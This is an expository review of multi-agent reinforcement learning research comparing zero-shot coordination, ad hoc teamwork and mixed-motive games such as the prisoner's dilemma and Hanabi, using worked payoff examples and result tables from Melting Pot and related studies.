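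Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, had developed the method, called a measurement layout. The contest version works in three steps:

1. For each demand in a scenario, subtract the level of the demand from the agent's assumed level of the matching ability.
2. Convert each difference into a number between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply these numbers, allow for noise, and compare the result with the score that the agent actually earned.

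A program then estimates which ability levels best explain all of a submission's scores. For example, if a submission does worse as a visitor than as a resident in several games, the estimate of its visitor ability falls. Because the model multiplies the numbers, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

The top-ranked submission did well on the visitor, defence and flexibility demands, but had the lowest estimated ability of the eight submissions on the prisoner's dilemma. All eight had low estimates for that game and for Allelopathic Harvest. One low-scoring submission was poor at almost everything but had the highest estimate for Allelopathic Harvest.

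Trivedi and colleagues checked the profiles by predicting scores on held-out scenarios. Predicting each submission's average score gave a mean squared error of 0.055, averaged across the eight submissions. The ability profiles reduced it to 0.026, and a standard machine-learning model that doesn't produce profiles reduced it to 0.013. The labels therefore contain useful information about scores, but the check was small, with 51 cases per submission and only a tenth of them held out in each of the three rounds of testing.

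### How far the profiles separate abilities

Accurate predictions don't show that each tag corresponds to a separate ability. *Beyond the high score*, a 2025 reanalysis of the contest, found that some of the original 16 tags were duplicates. The tags for partner choice, time pressure and ostracism applied to exactly the same scenarios. The tags for teaching and sanctioning also matched each other exactly, so no analysis of these scores could distinguish an agent that is good at teaching from one that is good at sanctioning.

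The reanalysis removed the duplicates and kept only tags associated with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, its model estimates an ability for each tag and a "base chance" that is used instead when a tag is absent. It multiplies the seven resulting numbers to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The top team's entry had a base chance of 0.837, so its predicted score in a scenario with none of the tags is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. If reciprocity is the only tag present, the entry's reciprocity ability of 0.416 replaces one of the seven factors, and the prediction falls to 0.14.

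The same entry had an estimated visitor ability of 0.974, in line with the first analysis. But this is higher than its base chance, so adding the visitor tag alone raises the predicted score from 0.29 to 0.33, even though the tag marks a demand that is supposed to make a scenario harder. The high estimate may partly reflect how well the visitor scenarios suited this entry's strategy, so it is weak evidence of a general skill at joining strangers.

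Higher-scoring entries had a higher base chance more consistently than they had stronger cooperative abilities. Some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. The entries did not differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure, possibly because few scenarios had these tags. The top team's teaching ability, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.93. The reanalysis left out differences between the four games, which might explain some of the apparent differences in ability.

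Burden and colleagues had tested the method on simulated agents whose true abilities one group of researchers knew and a second group did not. The ability tested was object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The second group described about 75 percent of the agents correctly. It failed to spot agents that imitated the ability by going to the last place they had seen the reward. It also underestimated an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups, because the model had no label for the type of task. Both weaknesses matter for the contest, because the winning entry used a separate hand-written program for each game and the first model left out 12 of the 16 tags.

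A later contest, for language-model agents, avoided one of these problems by fixing the tags before anyone entered. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from a simple baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But four of the five games had the persuasion tag, and the fifth was about haggling over prices, so the persuasion result could partly reflect other differences between haggling and the other four games. A stronger test would vary the need for persuasion within a single game and keep everything else the same.

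## Why zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork come apart

Because zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork assume different partners, an agent can do very well at one and fail at the other, even in the same game with the same shared payoff. Researchers disagree about whether this makes them different problems or versions of one problem.

### The dispute over definitions

Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) makes the same distinction. On this view, a method that solved ad hoc teamwork in general would also solve zero-shot coordination.

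Hu and colleagues had drawn the line elsewhere in 2020. Their agents only have to coordinate with partners that someone also prepared for strangers, and not with arbitrary self-play agents. Treutlein and colleagues argue that ad hoc teamwork comes down to finding a best response to a distribution of teammates, who may themselves be bad at playing with strangers. The two objectives can be written side by side:

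- Ad hoc teamwork: max over π of E[ J(π, ρ) ], with the teammate ρ drawn from a fixed pool
- Zero-shot coordination: max over L of E[ J(π₁, ρ₂) ], with π and ρ drawn from separate runs of the learning rule L

In ad hoc teamwork, the designer's choice changes only one of the two agents, whereas in zero-shot coordination, changing the learning rule changes both, so the designers can move together to a strategy that neither would choose alone.

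Many later papers use "zero-shot coordination" more loosely. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) note that the original formulation required partners trained by the same algorithm, while newer work also includes humans and agents trained by other methods. They adopt the broader meaning, which they consider closer to ad hoc teamwork. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) also uses the term broadly, pairing its Hanabi agents with 40 partners whose training did not prepare them for strangers. Other researchers, including Muglich and colleagues and Wolski and colleagues, still use the narrow meaning.

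The choice between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork affects what a designer may assume about the partner. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) consider only independently trained partners and treat ad hoc teamwork as a later step. In one of their games, two agents have seven steps to prepare and must then privately pick the same card out of five. Other-play stops them from relying on a habit such as "always pick green", but it gives them no way to settle on one of five equivalent cards. The researchers therefore let each agent see a map of where its partner's network is directing its attention. This method had the highest cross-play score in all three games they tried. But it needs a partner that produces such a map, which is a fair assumption when both designers use the method but not when the teammate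 is ten-year-old software.

The choice of definition also affects what counts as success. Off-belief learning, which interprets a partner's past moves as if they were random, has produced Hanabi agents that average 24.2 points out of 25 with one another but only 5.2 with agents produced by other methods. This result is close to a complete solution under the narrow definition but a failure under the broad one.

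### The best response to a pool of self-play agents

Treutlein and colleagues illustrate the difference with the one-shot lever game, which has nine levers worth 1.0 and one worth 0.9. Suppose an ad hoc agent trains with a large pool of self-play agents, each of which always pulls the same 1.0 lever, with all nine levers equally common across the pool. Pulling any 1.0 lever then earns 1/9 (about 0.11) on average, while the 0.9 lever earns nothing because no one in the pool pulls it. The best response is therefore any 1.0 lever, or a random mixture of them.

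If this agent plays with an other-play agent, which always pulls the 0.9 lever, the pair scores 0. The other-play agent also scores 0 with every member of the self-play pool. Each agent is optimal for its own test and gets the lowest possible score on the other test.

A different pool of partners would help the ad hoc agent, but more training or more self-play partners of the same kind would not. If a share p of the partners have prepared for strangers and so pull the 0.9 lever, pulling that lever earns 0.9p on average and pulling any other earns (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore the best response once p exceeds about 0.11, or roughly one partner in nine.

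Under Mirsky and colleagues' classification, the lever game therefore still formally counts as ad hoc teamwork, with other-play agents in the pool. But the theory of ad hoc teamwork takes the pool as given, and other-play agents exist only if their designers have already chosen a rule like other-play. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of choosing that rule.

*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) makes a related objection to ad hoc teamwork as a goal. It argues that trying to do well with any strong self-play policy is hopeless in games like Hanabi, where few such policies are suitable for coordinating with strangers.

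### Twenty rounds with visible choices

The one-shot game may seem unfair to ad hoc teamwork, since the agent has no chance to learn anything about its teammate. Suppose instead that the pair plays 20 rounds and that each player sees the other's choice after every round. Consider four simple rules:

- **Fixed:** always pull the same 1.0 lever.
- **Copy:** start with a random 1.0 lever, then pull whichever lever the partner pulled last.
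- **Randomise:** start with a random 1.0 lever. After a mismatch, pick at random between the two levers just played, and after a match, stay.
- **Odd lever:** always pull the 0.9 lever.

The table gives the average total for a pair over the 20 rounds.

| | Fixed partner | Copying partner | Randomising partner | Odd-lever partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 19.1 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| Randomise | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.2 |
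| Odd lever | 0 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 18.0 |

With a fixed partner, a copying agent has a one-in-nine chance of matching in the first round and then matches in all 19 later rounds, so it scores about 19.1 on average. Two copying agents average only 20/9, or about 2.2. One time in nine they start on the same lever, stay there and score 20. Otherwise, each moves to the lever the other has just left, and they keep swapping levers until the game ends and score 0.

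Randomising solves this problem. After a mismatch, two randomising agents have an even chance of matching in the next round, so on average they mismatch about 1.8 times and earn 18.2. A randomising agent earns the same on average with a fixed partner, because it moves to the partner's lever half the time. Treutlein and colleagues describe a 1999 algorithm by Boutilier that also has agents randomise between optimal actions until they coordinate.

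Repetition helps the copying agent, which would score 0 with an odd-lever partner in a single round but averages 17.1 over 20 rounds. A trained network might do worse than this hand-written rule, since no partner in a self-play pool ever pulls the odd lever. Repetition also changes the best choice for two well-prepared strangers, because two randomising agents earn slightly more than the 18.0 they would get by always pulling the odd lever.

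Whether an agent learns to copy or to randomise depends on its training partners. With fixed partners only, copying earns 19.1 and randomising 18.2, so agents learn to copy and then fail with one another. If more than 1 in 19 training partners are copiers, randomising earns more on average. Time to adapt can therefore narrow the gap between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork, depending on the training partners.

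### The same failure in trained agents

Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, found much the same pattern with neural networks. One of their tasks is a matching game of 20 trials in which agents see their partner's last three moves. In another, two agents meet at one of six landmarks, and in a third they build an object by applying tools in a compatible order. The researchers tested agents with fixed partners, each committed to one convention, and with adaptive partners, which could follow several conventions but not all of them. These are the average normalised returns when every convention paid the same:

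| Task and training method | Fixed partners | Adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| Matching: fictitious co-play | 95.2 | 65.9 |
| Matching: k-level training, five levels | 95.5 | 63.8 |
| Matching: ConventionPlay | 94.4 | 85.5 |
| Landmarks: fictitious co-play | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| Landmarks: k-level training, five levels | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Landmarks: ConventionPlay | 91.1 | 93.5 |
| Tools: fictitious co-play | 90.0 | 82.7 |
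| Tools: k-level training, five levels | 87.6 | 8.6 |
| Tools: ConventionPlay | 83.1 | 83.2 |

An agent that trains only with partners who never give way learns to follow. In the tool task, two followers can deadlock, each repeating non-committal actions while waiting for the other to commit. ConventionPlay adds training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. In the matching game, this lowered the score by less than one point with fixed partners and raised it by about 20 points with adaptive ones. The problem doesn't arise in every task. In the landmark task, all three methods did about as well with adaptive partners as with fixed ones.

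When some conventions earned more reward than others, ConventionPlay agents also learned to lead. With a partner fixed on the worst convention, they tried alternatives for three to six steps before adopting it, while most of the other agents adopted it within one to three. Across the tasks, Sriraman and colleagues report that this lowered reward by up to 5 percent with fixed partners and raised it by 10 to 50 percent with adaptive ones. They had made many of the adaptive test partners the same way as ConventionPlay's training partners, which favours their method, but it also outperformed the others with hand-written adaptive partners.

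### Cross-play between training methods

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, formally defined inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from different training methods instead of agents from separate runs of one method. They collected 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine methods and had every pair play 2,500 games. They also ran a one-sided test, in which agents from the more general methods played only with agents from three plain self-play methods. Their method, Any-Play, trains an agent with a partner that switches between many distinct styles of play. The table shows six of the nine methods.

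| Method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Plain self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 | – |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same, with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

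Adding other-play to SAD with the auxiliary task raised the same-method score by 4.4 points and left the score with other methods unchanged. Off-belief learning had the highest same-method score but the lowest score with other methods. Its separate runs converge on almost the same policy, so its agents coordinate very well with one another, but nothing in the other methods' training steers agents toward that policy.

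Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) confirmed this weakness with a more varied set of partners in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*. They then let the agents keep training with each new partner, which isn't allowed in zero-shot tests. Agents trained by off-belief learning needed millions of samples of play to adapt. In most cases, agents trained by independent Q-learning, a much simpler method, adapted just as quickly. So the agents that coordinated well without further learning did not necessarily learn quickly from a new partner.

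However, off-belief learning does not fail with all outside partners. It came first among the entrants in the 2025 challenge with human-like Hanabi partners. A likely reason is that it relies on the literal content of hints, which people also use. Knowing only that a partner comes from outside the method is therefore not enough to predict the score.

In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) looked for a more direct predictor. They tried all 900 pairings of 30 self-play agents from three methods, and estimated how often each test partner would make the same move as the agent's training partner. The more often the two partners' moves matched, the higher the agent and test partner tended to score together, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. This helps explain the results for off-belief learning, because a method that makes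 all its agents alike will get a high same-method score whether or not other agents play the same way.

Yu and colleagues also tried replacing a fifth of the training partner's moves with random alternatives during the last fifth of training. This raised both the same-method score and the score with other methods for all three methods. For one of them, the same-method score rose from 7.70 to 11.38 and the score with other methods rose from 9.97 to 12.14. Other-play lowered both scores for all three methods, whereas it produced large gains in Hu and colleagues' experiment, so its benefit seems to depend on details of the training set-up.

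More recent work suggests that how an agent represents the game also affects how well it cooperates with unfamiliar partners. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) described the cards, hints and possible moves in text and used a language model to process them. They trained their agents by ordinary self-play, with no pool of varied partners, yet these agents could cooperate with agents trained by other methods, even when those agents could not cooperate with one another. Preliminary results in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) suggest that teams that mix two language models avoid the usual sharp drop in cross-play scores.

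### How much a same-method score predicts

Across the nine methods in Lucas and Allen's experiment, the correlation between the same-method score and the score with other methods was only 0.24. Excluding off-belief learning raises it to 0.95.

That higher correlation may mainly reflect how well related methods work together, because most of the eight methods are closely related. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 92 used the same underlying way of combining the players' value estimates, and 74 also used SAD. In the one-sided test, the same-method score was a poor guide to performance with other partners, even without off-belief learning. SAD with only Any-Play added scored 13.5 with same-method partners and 6.4 with plain self-play partners, while SAD with the auxiliary task and other-play scored 22.1 and 5.6.

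An agent's scores with partners from other methods depend on which partners are in the pool. Lucas and Allen warn against comparing these scores between experiments, and point out that a pool full of agents prepared for strangers would favour methods of that kind. A same-method score has a clear meaning. Wolski and colleagues found that other-play agents did equally well across seeds and across versions of the code, which supports using the same-method score to predict what happens when designers agree on a method, but their experiment included no partners from other methods.

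A high same-method score also doesn't mean that people will like playing with an agent. Nekoei and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people scored about the same with an other-play agent and with one that followed hand-written rules, but strongly preferred the rule-based agent. Participants complained of a lack of mutual understanding and trust with the other-play agent. Lucas and Allen left open whether other-method scores would predict such preferences better. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) includes self-play, same-method and other-method scores among its candidate predictors.

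## Why skill in common-payoff games need not carry over to mixed-motive games

Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork make different assumptions about an agent's partner, but in both, the agent and its partner normally share a reward. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own reward. This difference may change the best policy even if the rules, moves and co-players stay the same.

### One prisoner's dilemma with two reward rules

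Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector whose co-player gets 0. A designer can turn this into a common-payoff game by giving both players the sum of the two rewards:

| Reward to each player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating now gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so "always cooperate" is optimal in both common-payoff tests. In zero-shot coordination, separate training runs should all learn it, because there is no arbitrary choice to make. In ad hoc teamwork, it is the best response to a teammate that always cooperates, always defects, or plays tit for tat (cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move).

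If each player now keeps its own reward and the game lasts 20 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 against a constant defector, while tit for tat earns 19 because it loses only the first round. Either strategy earns 60 against a tit-for-tat player. An agent that always defects earns 20 against another defector, 24 against tit for tat and 100 against an unconditional cooperator. The table gives the averages for two pools of co-players. Half of each pool always defects, and the column headings name the other half.

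| Agent's rule | Own reward: tit for tat | Own reward: unconditional cooperators | Shared reward: tit for tat | Shared reward: unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 110 | 110 |
| Tit for tat | 39.5 | 39.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Always defect | 22 | 60 | 41.5 | 70 |

"Always cooperate" comes first in both pools when rewards are shared, but in neither when they are separate. With separate rewards, the best of the three rules is tit for tat in one pool and constant defection in the other. If half the pool always defects and the rest is a mixture, tit for tat beats constant defection only when tit-for-tat players make up more than about 27 percent of the whole pool. An agent can't tell from the rules of the game which pool it will meet.

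Separate rewards can also make it worthwhile to test a co-player. Suppose half the pool always defects, a quarter plays tit for tat and a quarter always cooperates. Tit for tat averages 39.5 points and constant defection 41. A third agent defects in round one and keeps defecting if its co-player also defected. Otherwise it cooperates in round two. If the co-player retaliates in that round, the agent cooperates from then on, and if not, it defects for the rest of the game. This agent averages 49.25 because it gives up few points to find out which co-players it can exploit. With shared rewards, the same test would only lose points.

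*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) sets three aims for an agent that learns only from its own reward in games like this: to sustain cooperation, resist exploitation, and induce cooperation in a co-player that would otherwise defect. Common-payoff games give an agent no practice in resisting exploitation.

### Agents trained on shared rewards

Leibo and colleagues came close to this calculation when they compared self-interested agents with "prosocial" ones, which had learned from all players' rewards. They scored both kinds of agent on the focal players' rewards alone.

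The prosocial agents did worse overall. Leibo and colleagues attribute the agents' low test scores in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky to overfitting. The agents had learned only cooperative strategies in training, so defectors could exploit them.

That explanation covers two different problems. In a stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag do best, but hunting hare is safe. Suppose a pair of stag hunters gets 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 2, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. Against a hare hunter, the two players' rewards sum to 4 if the agent also hunts hare and 2 if it hunts stag. So an agent trained on shared rewards should switch to hare, and it could learn this by meeting a few hare hunters in training. More experience would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating gives a higher shared reward even against a constant defector.

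In Bach or Stravinsky, the test bots always chose the same composer, and the focal agent did best by choosing it too. A low score there looks more like a failure to follow a local convention than a case of exploitation.

In Clean Up, by contrast, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random play. A self-interested agent earns nothing while it cleans, but a prosocial agent shares in the rewards from apples that others eat.

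Sharing rewards also makes learning harder. An agent that receives points for what others did may learn to do little itself, so some of the prosocial agents' low scores may reflect poor learning rather than excessive trust. In Chicken, the bots gained a great deal from playing with prosocial agents, but their rewards became slightly less equal, probably because only some of the bots found a prosocial agent to exploit.

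Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 for Melting Pot 2.0, with three training runs per game. The prosocial agents again did worse overall and were again the only agents to beat random play in Clean Up. But they now had the best scores in Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and two of the apple-harvesting games. The bots, the scenarios and parts of the algorithms had changed since 2021, so it is unclear why Stag Hunt came out differently. Both papers conclude that a successful agent must balance self-interest and prosociality according to the situation.

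Some later work with these games does not test how agents handle conflicting interests. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports good results in four Melting Pot games, but it added up the players' rewards and left out the test bots. The paper states that it measures "cooperative performance rather than social generalisation".

### Whether varied co-players help in both kinds of game

In common-payoff games, the usual remedy for overfitting is to train with many partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that this generally works better than self-play for coordinating with people. It also finds that training with one partner on many different tasks helps an agent work with new partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines the two approaches by training a population of self-play agents across many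 generated environments, then training a new agent to cooperate with them. But Kang and colleagues point out that more variety is not always enough, even when everyone shares a payoff.

To find out whether variety helps in other kinds of game, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used the same method in four games. They trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents, and also sixteen in Capture the Flag. They then mixed agents from different populations. To measure variety, they estimated how often two agents from a population would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in all four games, but they produced better agents in only two:

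| Game | How interests relate | Effect of a larger training population |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Mixed motives: everyone gains if players leave apples to regrow, but each gains by eating them | No significant effect on rewards |
| Traffic Navigation | Coordination: players try to reach their own destinations without colliding | No significant effect on rewards |
| Overcooked | Common payoff | Higher rewards |
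| Capture the Flag | Competition between teams | Skill rating rose from 751 with one agent to 1,145 with sixteen |

The gap in Capture the Flag is equivalent to winning about nine matches in ten under the chess-derived rating system that McKee and colleagues used. In both games where variety helped, increasing the population from one agent to two brought a substantial gain, and further increases added less and less.

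The type of payoff can't fully explain the pattern, since variety made no difference in Traffic Navigation either. The experiment had only five training runs per population size in most games, so it could have missed a small effect. The HarvestPatch agents may also have differed in their moves without differing in how greedy they were. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can lead to the same outcome. They also cite earlier work in which HarvestPatch populations did benefit when their members had different preferences about how the group should share its rewards.

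The study also varied the number of maps used in training. On unfamiliar Overcooked maps, agents scored higher both when they had trained on more maps and when their partners had. In HarvestPatch, the highest earners had trained on a single map and joined a group trained on 10,000. The lowest earners had trained on many maps and joined a group trained on few. So in the mixed-motive game, some of the benefit of an agent's broader training seems to have gone to its co-players.

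Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, varied the motives of the training co-players. For each two-player game, they trained four bots. One was competitive, one cared only about its own reward, and two gave different weights to the other player's reward. They then trained a self-interested agent as a best response to these bots and tested it in ten Melting Pot scenarios per game.

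In Stag Hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. In Chicken, it correctly learned the reverse, giving way to aggressive players and exploiting cautious ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect on everyone. The four bots in its training pool had each learned to cooperate or defect regardless of what the other player did, and defection is the best response to both. This pool resembled the mix of constant defectors and unconditional cooperators in the worked example. The test also included bots that would cooperate for as long as the agent did, and the agent had never learned to work with them.

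The overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Agent | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to bots with varied motives | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 |
| Best response to self-interested bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 |
| Self-interested agent with no best-response stage | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
| Agent trained on the test scenario itself | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

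Varied motives helped only in Stag Hunt, and only slightly. In Chicken, the agent responded to its co-players but was less well suited to the test bots, most of which tended to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the best-response agents defected against every test bot, yet the ones trained with self-interested bots scored higher. Madhushani and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Each score is an average over only three training runs, so small differences may not mean much.

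In a common-payoff game, the main risk of training with a wider range of partners is that some will be useless to learn from. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also matters whether the co-players respond to how the agent treats them. If none do, the agent can learn that cooperating never increases its payoff, even when the pool includes both very generous and very selfish players.

### When players prefer different ways of cooperating

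Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody wants to exploit anybody. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together, but each prefers a different composer. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both players received the sum of their rewards, attending either concert together would give them 5 each, and the choice would be purely a matter of convention. With separate rewards, each player would like the other to give way.

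Suppose the pair plays 20 rounds, and each player starts with its own favourite. A stubborn player never changes its choice, while a flexible player repeats its choice after a match and picks at random after a mismatch. If at least one player is flexible, they match in about 18 rounds on average. The table lists the row player's total first, then the column player's.

| | Flexible | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
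| Flexible | 45, 45 | 36, 54 |
| Stubborn | 54, 36 | 0, 0 |

If rewards were shared, any pair that included a flexible player would score about 90 each and two stubborn players would score 0, so flexibility would never be a disadvantage. A stubborn player does better than a flexible one when rewards are separate, as long as fewer than one in five co-players are stubborn. But if all designers build stubborn agents for this reason, their agents will earn nothing when they meet.

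Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, point out that this version at least has a fair solution. If both players can see the same coin toss, they can let it choose the concert, which gives each an average of 2.5 per round. They consider a lopsided version harder, in which Bach pays 4 and 1 and Stravinsky pays 2 and 2. Three reasonable standards now recommend three different outcomes:

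- **Highest total:** Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2.
- **Best result for the worse-off player:** Stravinsky, because 2 is more than 1.
- **Highest product of the two payoffs:** a coin toss, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

Two designers may both want a fair agent and still build agents that can't agree. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It can't arise in a common-payoff game, because every player ranks the outcomes the same way.

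They tested it with two kinds of learning algorithm already known to produce cooperation. One takes into account how the other player will learn from its actions. The other cooperates according to a fixed standard of fairness and punishes a co-player that departs from it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where cooperation can take only one obvious form, separately trained agents usually cooperated in cross-play. In the lopsided concert game and a lopsided version of the Coin Game, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents used the same standard, and sharply when they used different ones. The second kind of agent also treated some of its co-player's attempts at fairness as defection and punished them in the lopsided Coin Game.

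Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If an agent notices that its co-player is following another standard in the set, it picks again at random instead of punishing. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. But if an agent accepts two standards and its co-player accepts only one of them, the agent ends up following that one. Flexibility therefore makes cooperation more reliable but the agent easier to exploit. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, though it does not arise in common-payoff games.

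### Teammates whose goals only partly overlap

Ad hoc teamwork allows teammates to have some goals of their own, but researchers have rarely tested this. They have also paid little attention to teams containing adversaries, as Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, point out. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* takes a first step by testing agents whose teammates share all, some or none of their goals. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and the agent can achieve it, either alone or with a teammate who also wants it:

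worthwhile goals = agent's goals ∩ (teammates' goals ∪ goals achievable alone)

The study used two games. In the first, two agents move around a grid with a goal tile in each corner and one in the centre. A corner gives a reward only if both agents go there, and each then receives 1 or 0 depending on its own goals. The centre gives a reward of 0.2, and an agent can reach it alone. Neither agent can move again after stepping on a goal tile. In the second game, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums. Each agent's goals include only certain fruits, and some fruits take two agents to pick. In both games, the agent receives a slightly noisy signal of its teammate's goals.

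An agent can make three kinds of mistake in these games. It can pursue something that gives it no reward, it can try to collaborate when the teammate has no interest in the goal, or it can settle for working alone when collaboration would bring more reward. Ordinary ad hoc teamwork tests, in which everyone shares one goal, can't reveal the second mistake.

The researchers trained each method 20 times and tested every trained agent in 1,000 episodes for each level of overlap. In the grid game, all the methods did about as well as a hand-written policy with access to everyone's goals when the goals overlapped fully or partly. They did considerably worse when the goals didn't overlap at all, because the agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. In that case, a standard learning algorithm with no special mechanism for dealing with teammates chose the correct tile less than 30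 percent of the time.

The rewards may encourage this mistake. If the teammate goes to the corner with probability p, an agent that goes there earns p on average, while one that goes to the centre always earns 0.2. An agent that can't tell what its teammate will do should therefore go to the corner whenever it thinks p is above 0.2. An agent that over-collaborates can thus earn a good average while failing badly with every teammate that doesn't go to the corner.

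The paper's method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. The agent first learns to pursue each kind of goal by imitating recorded behaviour, then learns by trial and error which goal to choose. GRILL earned more than the three comparison methods at every level of overlap in both games. In the fruit game, it pursued worthwhile goals more than 90 percent of the time. But it still worked alone too often when the teammate shared its goals, and did so slightly more often than the other methods.

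A variant of GRILL also learns to predict the teammate's actions. With the usual clear signal of the teammate's goals, it earned only 5.5 percent more than plain GRILL in the fruit game. The advantage grew to 95.2 percent with a very noisy signal and 142.6 percent with no signal. Modelling the teammate is therefore most useful when the agent must infer the teammate's goals from behaviour alone.

These games still involve much less conflict of interest than a prisoner's dilemma. A teammate with different goals goes elsewhere and has no reason to mislead the agent or exploit its help. The study shows that agents can have trouble deciding when to cooperate even without any threat of exploitation.

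### What does carry over

Learning to identify a stranger from its behaviour is useful in both kinds of game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played another learning agent in half of its episodes and a randomly drawn fixed strategy in the other half. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the moves alone what kind of co-player it was facing.

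Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate with one another under both learning algorithms tested. They defected if the researchers either removed the fixed strategies from training or told the agents at the start whom they were playing. So the agents learned to cooperate only when they had to identify their co-players, which ad hoc teamwork also trains agents to do.

Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the fixed strategies only. It learned to recognise each one and respond well within an episode, but this ability wasn't enough by itself. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it, making cooperation just attractive enough for the frozen agent while keeping most of the gain.

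With the payoffs used earlier, suppose a co-player cooperates in two rounds out of every three as long as the agent always cooperates, and defects permanently if the agent ever defects. An agent that always cooperates averages 2 per round, while one that defects soon earns only 1 per round. The best response is therefore to always cooperate, which lets the extorting co-player average about 3.67. In a common-payoff game, an agent that best-responds to a fixed partner can't be exploited in this way, because the partner gains only when the agent does.

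When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more. In the full experiment, the fixed strategies kept the agents responsive to their co-players, and the other learning agents gave them practice against players that tried to exploit that responsiveness. A pool of fixed partners, however varied, does not provide this practice.

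## Why a high Melting Pot score need not mean good coordination or teamwork

Success in common-payoff games is weak evidence of how an agent will do in mixed-motive games, and vice versa. Melting Pot's main score leaves out the background players' rewards, so it doesn't fall when focal players gain at their expense. Much of the suite rewards abilities such as reciprocity and self-defence, but two players can have these abilities and still not know which of several equally good conventions to adopt, or how to do a task that needs both of them.

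### Gains at an outsider's expense

Suppose two focal players and one bot each hold land that earns 100 points. The focal players remove the bot, destroying land worth 30 points in the attack, and split the remaining 270. The focal score rises from 100 to 135, while the total for all three players falls from 300 to 270. If an action raises the focal players' combined points by G and lowers the bots' by L, the focal score goes up whenever G is above zero, but the total goes up only if G is larger than L. Here G is 70 and L is 100, so the attack would lower a score based on the whole group's result.

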